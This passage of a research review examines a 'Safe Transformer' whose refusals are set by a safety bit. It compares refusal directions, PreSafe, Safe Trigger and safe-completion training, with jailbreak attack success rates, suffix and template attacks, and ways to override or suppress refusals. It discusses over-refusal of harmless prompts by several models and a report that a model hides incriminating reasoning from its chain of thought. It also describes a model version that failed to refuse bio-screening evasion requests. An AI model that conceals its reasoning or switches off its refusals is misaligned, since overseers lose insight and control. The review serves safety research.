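The average rate of harmful answers is about 91% lower than the original model's and 87% lower than the fine-tuned model's. On DangerousQA and CatQA, the rate ranges from 0% to 0.7%, which matches the abstract's description of it as near zero. That description does not fit AdversarialQA with the suffix, where the eos version gave 102 harmful answers to 500 questions and the fine-tuned model gave 29. Those 102 make up most of the eos version's 132 harmful answers in the whole experiment.

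Feng and colleagues offer two reasons why the encoder failed on AdversarialQA with the suffix: the dataset's questions differ from the encoder's training prompts, and the suffix shifts the safety logit. Both seem necessary, since the encoder did well on AdversarialQA without the suffix and on the other two sets with it. Averaging the logits over all tokens barely helped, even though the suffix is only part of the prompt. Perhaps the encoder's bidirectional attention lets the suffix affect the logits of the earlier tokens too.

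The encoder may have failed more often than 20.4% of the time. A harmful answer requires the encoder to set the bit to 1 and the old weights then to comply. The original Llama gave harmful answers to 29.6% of these prompts. If the model with the bit at 1 behaved the same way, and the encoder's errors had nothing to do with the old refusals, the encoder passed about

$$\frac{0.204}{0.296} \approx 69\%$$

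of them. Llama's earlier training would then have hidden most of the encoder's mistakes. Attack results with the bit held at 1 would test this estimate.

The zeros elsewhere in the table are less impressive than they look. All 1,250 questions are harmful, so a model with its bit stuck at 0 would score 0% throughout, and this encoder flags most alarming-sounding prompts whether or not they are harmful. The templates also aren't very effective against this small Llama. Compared with plain questions, the suffix made the original model safer on all three question sets, and the chain-of-utterances template made it safer on two. None of the templates was optimised against the encoder, and Bosco and Srinivasan's detector performed worse on a transformer under that kind of attack.

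### How much depends on the judge

The original Llama's 42% refusal rate on unsafe prompts is low for a chat model and worth checking by hand. In Röttger and colleagues' tests of a Mistral model with a safety prompt, human annotators counted 96.5% of the replies to unsafe prompts as full or partial refusals, while a program that matched stock phrases counted 67%. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) reports that such programs miss refusals by fine-tuned models, and that how many they miss depends on each model's style. It uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge instead.

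The Safe Transformer learned its refusals from 12 fixed sentences, which any judge would recognise. The original Llama's refusals are probably more varied, so a judge that looked for stock phrases would miss some of them. This would make the original look less safe and exaggerate the improvement.

An answer to an unsafe prompt also isn't always harmful, since it can engage with a hateful question and condemn it. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) therefore uses one judge for harmful content and another for compliance. The 122 unsafe prompts that the Safe Transformer didn't refuse with the bit at 1 may not all have led to harmful answers.

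### What happened to the model's other abilities

| Test (accuracy, %) | Original | Fine-tuned | Safe Transformer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 72.0 | 73.0 | 70.7 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 44.8 | 45.7 | 40.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 46.2 | 45.6 | 41.7 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 36.1 | 33.6 | 24.0 |

HellaSwag and MMLU offer four choices per question, so guessing scores about 25%. A drop of 4.5 points therefore removes more than a fifth of this Llama's score above guessing, though Feng and colleagues call the losses on knowledge tasks modest. On GSM8K, the model gave a third fewer correct answers.

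The Safe Transformer paper gives two possible causes for the model's drop on GSM8K: the lack of mathematics in the training data and the loss of reasoning steps in the bottleneck. The paper's fine-tuned model, trained on the same helpful answers and also without mathematics, lost 2.5 points, while the Safe Transformer lost 12.1. The missing mathematics therefore seems to explain only about a fifth of the drop.

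The rest must come from the new layers, the random codes or the 9,000 refusals, none of which the fine-tuned model had. The random codes are a plausible cause, since they disturb the hidden states at every position and a long calculation can fail at any step. Holding $u$ at one setting during the test would be an easy way to find out. Researchers could check the effect of the refusals by training an ordinary Llama on the same contrastive pairs with a written tag in place of the bit, much as Jain and colleagues did.

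There is also some doubt about what the table measures, because Feng and colleagues label the setting both as $s = 1$ and as automatic mode. If they held the bit at 1, the scores don't reflect any refusals the encoder would have made. An automatic run might lose further points by refusing harmless questions, since MMLU covers subjects such as medicine and law.

### A baseline that never learned to refuse

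The fine-tuned model in the tables isn't a safety fine-tuning baseline, although the abstract compares the Safe Transformer with "safety fine-tuning baselines". Its training data consisted of 9,000 harmless prompts with helpful answers, without the paired refusals or the 18,000 unsafe prompts used to train the encoder. Feng and colleagues say they included it to separate the effect of the architecture from that of fine-tuning on helpful data, which it does. But comparing the Safe Transformer with this model can't establish whether a safety bit works better than safety training.

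Training on helpful answers alone often makes models less safe. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, found that several popular models trained this way were highly unsafe. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* gives an example in which Llama-3.2-1B switched from a safe reply to an unsafe one after fine-tuning on 15,000 Alpaca examples. Feng and colleagues' model nevertheless became safer on average after fine-tuning, although its attack success rate on CatQA under the chain-of-utterances template more than tripled. GPT-4 wrote the model's training answers, so some of GPT-4's caution may have carried over. Bianchi and colleagues note that models trained on ChatGPT conversations inherit some of ChatGPT's safeguards.

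A fair comparison would be to fine-tune Llama on the same helpful answers plus the same 18,000 unsafe prompts, each paired with one of the 12 refusals. This would show how much of the Safe Transformer's drop from 16.59% to 2.2% comes from the bit and how much comes from training on harmful prompts. *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals* includes a similar comparison, between a model with a classification token and a model fine-tuned without it on the same prompts and refusals.

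Other experiments give some idea of the likely result. Bianchi and colleagues added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions. A few hundred made the models substantially safer with little effect on standard ability tests, but too many made them refuse some safe prompts. Kim and Kim tried refusals without explanations, the form closest to Feng and colleagues' 12 sentences. With 256 of these in its training data, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 2% to 3% of plain harmful questions and 48% of XSTest's safe prompts. On four harder collections, which include jailbreaks, it still complied with 25% of harmful prompts on average.

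Ordinary safety training would probably match the Safe Transformer on plain questions and might do worse under attack. It's hard to predict which would refuse more safe prompts. Kim and Kim's 48% is better than the Safe Transformer's 32.8%, but their model was eight times larger. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the 1B Llama with different shares of safety data and report that false refusals on XSTest rose from 63% with no safety examples to 86% when half the data was safety examples. The 63% is surprisingly high for a model fine-tuned without safety examples, so the rise is more informative than the levels. The rise suggests that a small model trained this way could over-refuse as much as the encoder does.

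The fine-tuned model has no override, so if it matched the Safe Transformer in every safety test, that would weaken the claim that the bit makes the model safer, but not the claim that it makes refusals controllable.

### The same encoder used as a filter

The controllability tests lack a baseline that pairs a separate classifier with a canned refusal. Building it would take almost no extra work, because after Stage 1 the encoder already exists and Llama's weights are unchanged. A developer could stop there, return one of the 12 refusals whenever the encoder flags a prompt, and otherwise let the original model reply.

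The published numbers allow a rough forecast of how this filter would do on XSTest. The encoder flagged between 156 and 168 of the 250 safe prompts, and the original Llama failed to answer 13. The filter would therefore let through answers to between 69 and 94 safe prompts, compared with 82 for the Safe Transformer. An operator could read and overrule the same logit just as easily, and would then get the original model's answers. The original model answers 237 safe prompts, compared with 238 for the Safe Transformer when overruled, and scores 36.1% on GSM8K, compared with the Safe Transformer's 24.0%.

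If the forecast is right, Stage 2 adds little for refusal, and it lowers the model's math score by a third. Bosco and Srinivasan ran this comparison for their own gate and found that a fixed refusal message did about as well. Feng and colleagues would answer that a filter is a separate part that someone can remove. A company that runs its own model has less reason to worry about the filter being removed than about the lower math score.

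Stage 2 could be more valuable for switches other than refusal. Feng and colleagues suggest, but don't test, training bits that choose between C and Python code, English and Chinese, two characters in a role-play, or formal and casual style. The upper layers would have to follow the bit in these cases, because a canned message can replace a refusal but not a program in C. CTRL's control codes already make similar choices with a tag in the text.

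### Feng and colleagues' replies on data and scale

Feng and colleagues acknowledge the over-refusal and loss of ability and attribute both largely to narrow training data. They expect more varied data to improve the classifier and preserve more of the model's abilities.

For the classifier, this is plausible, and an obvious next step would be for Stage 1 to include harmless prompts that look dangerous. An operator could also try lowering the cutoff, which requires no retraining. Safe and unsafe prompts in the held-out test set had average logits of about 17 and −14, which leaves a lot of room below the current cutoff of zero. A cutoff of −5, for example, would let through any safe XSTest prompt with a logit between −5 and 0, but also any unsafe prompt in that range. If the Python question's logit is close to −14, no useful cutoff will let it through, and only new training data can help.

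For general abilities, the explanation is weaker, because the fine-tuned model trained on equally narrow answers and kept most of its math score.

They also say they don't know how the design behaves in larger models. A larger Llama would have richer hidden states for the encoder to read, and might recover better from random codes. It would probably also have stronger refusals of its own, so more refusals could remain when the bit is set to 1. No replication, larger version or follow-up study of the Safe Transformer appears to have come out by early December 2026. All the results come from one research group and one model with a billion weights, and the tables for attacks and abilities give single figures with no measure of variation between training runs.

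### Who may set the bit

The override that lets the model answer the Python question can also switch off the safeguard. Feng and colleagues reply that this requires direct access to the model's internals, whereas a jailbreak needs only a prompt. They consider the risk acceptable for research and say that a deployed version would need access controls on whatever interface sets the bit.

Someone who already had the Safe Transformer's weights would gain almost nothing by setting the bit to 1. With that setting, the model failed to refuse 122 of XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts, compared with 116 for the original Llama, which anyone can download. Improving the override would increase the danger, because a fully effective one would remove every refusal. William_S described this trade-off for refusal markers in 2023.

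Feng and colleagues don't specify what the controls should be. A provider that hosts the model could let any monitoring system set the bit to 0 but only named staff set it to 1. Each override could reasonably cover only one request, since the same user's next prompt might be about killing a person. The provider could also log the encoder's logit, the final bit and the account that changed it, so that a reviewer could see when someone had overruled the encoder.

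A single bit can't express whom an exception is for or what it covers. *Controllable Safety Alignment* notes that social norms vary between cultures and regions and that users have different safety needs, so it trains models to follow written "safety configs" instead of one fixed standard. A config can allow one subject and forbid another, while the safety bit can only accept or override the encoder's classification of the whole request. A provider that wanted such distinctions would have to write them into the rules about who may set the bit and for which prompts.

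## Safety training without a separate variable, 2024 to 2026

Research on finished chat models suggests that ordinary safety training is more readable than Feng and colleagues claim. They argue for a safety bit partly because, in their view, ordinary training spreads the decision to refuse over billions of weights, which makes it unreadable. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) traced refusal in 13 chat models largely to one direction in their hidden states. Later studies found more structure, some of which bears on what a refusal variable should record.

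### Harm and refusal at two different tokens

Researchers usually find such a direction by averaging hidden states over two sets of prompts and subtracting:

$$d = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h(x) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

If $A$ holds harmful prompts that the model refuses and $B$ holds harmless prompts that it answers, the direction could represent harm, refusal or both. To separate the two, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected harmful instructions that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. They then checked which group of correctly handled prompts each mistake resembled.

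At the last token of the user's instruction, the hidden states grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, so a harmful instruction that the model accepted still looked like the other harmful ones. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that closes the user's turn, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse or comply. If a model wrongly refuses the Python question, its hidden states would presumably resemble those for harmless instructions at the end of the question and those for refused instructions a few tokens later.

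Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the two directions have different effects. To each instruction, they added a question asking whether the instruction could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" for yes or "No" for no. Pushing the hidden states of a harmless instruction along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Without the added question, either push could make the model refuse a harmless instruction.

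The Safe Transformer uses one bit for both harm and compliance. SafeSwitch estimates them separately, which fits these results better. Separate estimates matter most when the two disagree. Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal high, so a log of the harm signal could reveal attacks that the model's behaviour doesn't.

Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, on the harm signal. It correctly classified 75% of persuasion jailbreaks that had worked against Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. The signal also changed little when fine-tuning taught a model to accept harmful instructions, so it is a useful, if imperfect, way to detect harm. *HARC* (2026) treats the separation between the harm and refusal directions as a weakness and fine-tunes the model so that they go together. This may make refusals more robust, but it doesn't give the operator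 a new setting to control.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated 11 refusal directions, each from at least 32 prompts of one kind and an equal number of harmless ones. The kinds included hate speech, help with crimes, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as a person. The researchers compared the directions by cosine similarity:

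$$\cos(r_a, r_b) = \frac{r_a \cdot r_b}{\|r_a\|\,\|r_b\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were close to 0. Refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals over missing information or missing abilities.

Joad and colleagues then steered the model along each direction and tested it on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The original model had refused half of each group. Every direction had much the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. The choice of direction mostly changed the wording of the refusals, which ranged from statements of policy to requests for clarification. They compare this shared effect to a single control knob.

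Geometry may explain part of the result, since at a cosine of 0.5, a push of 100 along one direction is also a push of 50 along the other. But it can't explain the pairs at nearly right angles. Joad and colleagues looked for an explanation for those using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few active features chosen from many thousands. They found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal, plus others tied to a particular topic or style.

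An operator could use such a direction to control refusals, but only crudely. Unlike a category token, it can't single out one kind of request, so pushing along the "crime" direction makes the model refuse more requests of every kind. With the safety direction suppressed, the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of CoCoNot's requests outside the safety category.

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) found redundant refusal features that stay inactive until others are suppressed. A log of active features would therefore omit some that could produce a refusal.

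### Copying refusal from one model to another

To locate refusal, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied selected weights from a safety-trained model into a model with the same architecture but no safety training. They then counted how many harmful prompts the hybrid refused. They did this with two pairs of models, and each test used 30 prompts that the safety-trained model refused and its partner answered.

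| Pair | Weights copied | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RealSafe-R1-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Attention | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| | MLP | 19 | 17 | 27 |
| saferlhf_ultra_sft and Llama-3.1-8B | Attention | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| | MLP | 21 | 4 | 17 |

MLPs are the networks that transform each token's vector after attention. They clearly accounted for more of the refusal behaviour than attention did, but they also hold roughly four to seven times as many weights in these two architectures, so some advantage was to be expected.

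Comparing blocks of four layers avoids this problem because every block is the same size. Zong and colleagues built up hybrids one MLP block at a time, always adding the block that increased refusals the most. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, in models with 28 and 32 layers. In five of the six searches, adding another block sometimes reduced refusals, and some partial sets did better than copying every block.

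Copying all of RealSafe's MLP weights transferred mistaken refusals along with proper ones, and the hybrid refused 11 of 30 harmless prompts. Copying the attention weights caused no mistaken refusals. The Llama hybrid refused no harmless prompts, but it was tested on only five.

So the weights behind refusal are less scattered than Feng and colleagues suggest. Their complaint about control is better supported, because none of these studies found a place where an operator could reverse one mistaken refusal without affecting the others.

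### PreSafe: a safety signal used only in training

An explicit signal can also serve as a training aid. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, worked on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They found that the models they tested were much safer with the chain of thought switched off. Their method, PreSafe, therefore trains the model to settle the question of safety before it starts to reason:

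1. A safe model, such as the same model without its chain of thought, responds to a set of prompts. The researchers record whether it refuses each one.
2. A small classifier based on BERT learns to predict these refusals. It then assigns a refusal probability to each prompt in a larger set.
3. The reasoning model gets a temporary safety head, a single linear layer that reads the average of its last hidden states over the prompt. Training adjusts the head and the model together so that the head's output matches the classifier's probability.
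4. At the same time, ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model to refuse harmful prompts directly and to reason about harmless ones.

The combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the fine-tuning loss and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ is the error of the safety head. The structure resembles Li and Kim's classification token, with one large difference. Chen and colleagues discard both the head and the classifier after training, so the finished model has no variable to read or set.

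Setting $\lambda$ to zero shows what the head contributed. The table gives attack success rates for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, in percent.

| Training | StrongReject | WildJailbreak |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (original model) | 66.0 | 64.4 |
| Fine-tuning without the head's loss | 11.2 | 53.6 |
| Full PreSafe | 5.4 | 18.8 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model refused most of the plainly harmful requests in StrongReject. On WildJailbreak, which disguises its harmful requests, most of the improvement came from the safety head. These results are good evidence for Li and Kim's idea that an explicit signal makes refusals more reliable, and the test is cleaner than their own because no monitor intervenes during generation. It covers only one model, though, and counts any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack.

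PreSafe largely preserved reasoning ability on mathematics and science tests. The six trained models refused between 7.0% and 13.8% of 500 harmless Alpaca instructions. Training raised the refusal rate in four models and lowered it in the two Qwen3 models. Few Alpaca prompts sound alarming, so the models could well be more likely to refuse the Python question.

A developer could keep the head and log its output with almost no extra compute. That would make the judgment readable but not overridable. The model doesn't use the head's output to generate the reply, so changing that output by hand would have no effect.

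### A safety check written before the answer

PreSafe moves the decision ahead of the reasoning, while *Adaptive and Explicit &lt;safe&gt;* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts it afterwards. Miao, Li and colleagues gave two reasoning models the prompts that had just drawn unsafe answers, along with the reasoning the models had written, and asked for a safety review. The models identified the risk in 45% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the test set, so they could often recognise the danger but had lacked a step for doing so.

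Safe Trigger, a method from Miao and colleagues, adds a safety review between a model's reasoning and its answer. For a risky prompt, the model writes a tagged passage in which it reviews the request, checks whether its reasoning took the risk into account, and then gives guidance for the answer. For an ordinary prompt, the model leaves the passage out.

Fine-tuning used 30,000 examples, split evenly between general, harmful and jailbreak prompts, and the model being trained wrote all the replies itself. A round of DPO on jailbreak prompts followed. It ranked replies in this order:

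- safe answer with the check
- safe answer without the check
- unsafe answer with the check
- unsafe answer without the check.

For Qwen3-8B, the share of WildJailbreak prompts that drew unsafe answers fell from 42.8% to 23.2%. With SafePath, an earlier method that trains the model to start its reasoning with a short safety prefix, the share was 36.95%. Over-refusal on XSTest's safe prompts fell from 3.2% to 2.0%, so the gain didn't come from refusing safe prompts more often. These figures don't show whether it works better to decide before or after reasoning, because PreSafe's WildJailbreak results used a different selection of prompts and a different judge.

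The passage works much like William_S's refusal marker. An operator can see whether it is present before the answer appears, and its text gives a reason. But the ranking puts a safe answer without the check above an unsafe one with it, so an operator can't infer from a missing check that the model will answer, or from a completed one that the answer will be safe. The passage is also free text, so a person or program has to interpret it.

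Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can control its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. A refusal variable stored as a bit or a probability could also mislead an operator, but researchers can test it by setting it to different values and checking whether the reply changes, and a test like that is harder to define for written reasoning.

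### The case against deciding yes or no

All the designs so far assume that the right response to a prompt is either an answer or a refusal. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) reject this assumption in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, which describes OpenAI's method for GPT-5. They give the example of two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material. OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered the neutrally worded prompt and refused the more suspicious one, because refusal training had taught it to judge the user's intent from the wording instead of judging how dangerous the requested information was.

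Safe-completion training judges the reply instead. It starts with supervised fine-tuning on three kinds of response: a direct answer, a "safe-completion" that stays general and leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each reply for safety $s$ and helpfulness $h$, both between 0 and 1, and multiplies them:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

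With made-up scores for helpfulness and safety, a complete but dangerous answer might get $1 \times 0 = 0$. A bare apology is safe but barely helpful, so it might get $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$. A general explanation that points to professional standards might get $0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$. A minor violation lowers the safety score $s$ without reducing it to zero, so the penalty grows with the severity of the harm.

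The most informative test compares two models with the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training, one trained to refuse and the other to give safe-completions. Yuan and colleagues also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways besides their safety training. Three to five outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated the replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

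| Reviewers' ratings | Matched model, refusal training | Matched model, safe-completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Share of replies rated safe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Share of comparisons won on helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

Automatic grading gave similar results on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. In the matched pair, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking scored 9 percentage points higher than o3 on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones.

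The grader also rated the matched model's replies to malicious prompts more than a point higher for helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of this gain comes from the scale itself, on which a hard refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety advice scores 2. The reviewers' preferences are better evidence, because nobody told them how to score a refusal.

Unsafe replies also became less dangerous. On 620 biology prompts, the grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. An attack success rate would not show this change, because it counts a vague unsafe reply the same as a full set of instructions.

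Neither model in the matched pair had an explicit safety signal, so the experiment doesn't compare safe-completions with a refuse token or a safety bit. But the fireworks example is a problem for any variable with only two values, because "answer" releases the details and "refuse" turns away a licensed technician who needed only the relevant standards.

### Safe-completions in current models

OpenAI still uses the approach. The GPT-6 Astra system card and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, both group their main content tests under the heading "Safe Completions". The Astra card's main measure is the safe completion rate, the share of test cases in which the model's response and actions stay within policy. OpenAI measures unnecessary refusals separately and reports that Astra improved on both measures.

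These models still refuse some requests. Under the policy Yuan and colleagues describe, the model refuses a user who states a clear intention to cause harm, even if the requested information would otherwise be allowed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also reports refusal rates for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which were 91.5% for Astra and 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the same announcement, OpenAI describes an external control that makes the model refuse a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts the company considers higher risk. This is close to a control code in manual mode, since the setting depends on the account and not on how the model interprets the prompt. It applies to a whole class of requests, so it wouldn't help an operator who wanted to reverse one refusal.

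Developers who train a model this way have to test it to find out whether it still refuses. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra that rarely refused requests for help with evading screening when OpenAI's separate biological classifiers were switched off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the outer filter compensated for the model's own failure to refuse. A readable variable might have made the change easier to diagnose, but testers would still have had to run the right prompts.

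### Declining because the model doesn't know

A model may also decline because it can't give a reliable answer, which researchers call abstention. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, tested how separate abstention and safety refusal are inside three models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They calculated a direction for each of three kinds of unanswerable question: reading questions whose answer isn't in the text, mathematics problems with no solution, and questions with a false premise. They then extracted the component the three directions had most in common.

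Pushing the models along this shared direction made them abstain on 88% to 93% of answerable trivia questions from a dataset not used to find the direction. The replies differed from safety refusals. When Lim and colleagues asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, the abstention direction made Llama deny that any such person existed, while the refusal direction made it reply, "I can't provide information on that."

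The two behaviours were linked, though. When the researchers used the same direction to make the models abstain less, the models also stopped refusing 72% to 100% of harmful test requests. The overlap between the abstention and refusal directions explains only part of this effect. The abstention direction came from only harmless data, so a developer who wanted a model to say "I don't know" less often could accidentally weaken its safety training.

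Jain and colleagues' single refuse token covers dangerous, incomplete and unanswerable questions, because CoCoNot includes all three. An operator who reads "refuse" in the log therefore can't tell whether the model judged the request harmful or merely unanswerable. Forcing an answer may release dangerous information in the first case and lead the model to make something up in the second, which is an argument for recording the two decisions separately.

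### A variable with more than two values

Nothing requires a refusal variable to be binary. OpenAI's three kinds of response could each have a token, in the same way that Jain and colleagues gave each category of refusal its own, and abstention could have a fourth. The contrastive pairs from the Safe Transformer would become sets. If every prompt appeared equally often with each of $n$ response types, a model that ignored the variable would add at least

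$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \ln q_k \;\geq\; \ln n$$

nats to its average loss per reply, where $q_k$ is the probability it gives to type $k$. For three types this is 1.10, compared with 0.69 for two, so the incentive to follow the variable would be stronger.

Training data for a "general answer without operational detail" would be harder to write than data for refusals. Feng and colleagues could pair harmless prompts with refusals because a stock refusal fits any prompt, but a question about the capital of France has no natural answer of this more general kind. Sensible examples would need dual-use prompts, and the matching direct answers would contain the details that the developer wants to withhold.

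Alternatively, the variable could decide only the clear cases. With $p$ as the estimated probability that a request is harmful, and two cutoffs $a < b$, the system could follow the rule

$$\text{mode} = \begin{cases} \text{answer} & p < a \\ \text{safe-completion} & a \leq p \leq b \\ \text{refuse} & p > b \end{cases}$$

and leave everything in the middle to a model trained on the safety of its output. This needs a detector whose middle values mean something. The Safe Transformer's encoder tends to give extreme logits, which would leave almost nothing between the cutoffs.

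The variable could also control whether the model refuses, while other methods shape how it refuses. *ALTSTEER* takes a similar approach, keeping the boundary between refusing and answering but steering refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives. That would address the complaint about unhelpful apologies but not the fireworks question, where the difficulty is deciding how much to tell.

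Partial answers would also make an override harder to test. Evaluators can set a binary variable to "answer" and count the refusals that remain. A model trained on safe-completions might respond to the same setting with a fluent reply that leaves out the detail the user needed. That reply wouldn't be counted as a refusal, so evaluators would also have to check its content.
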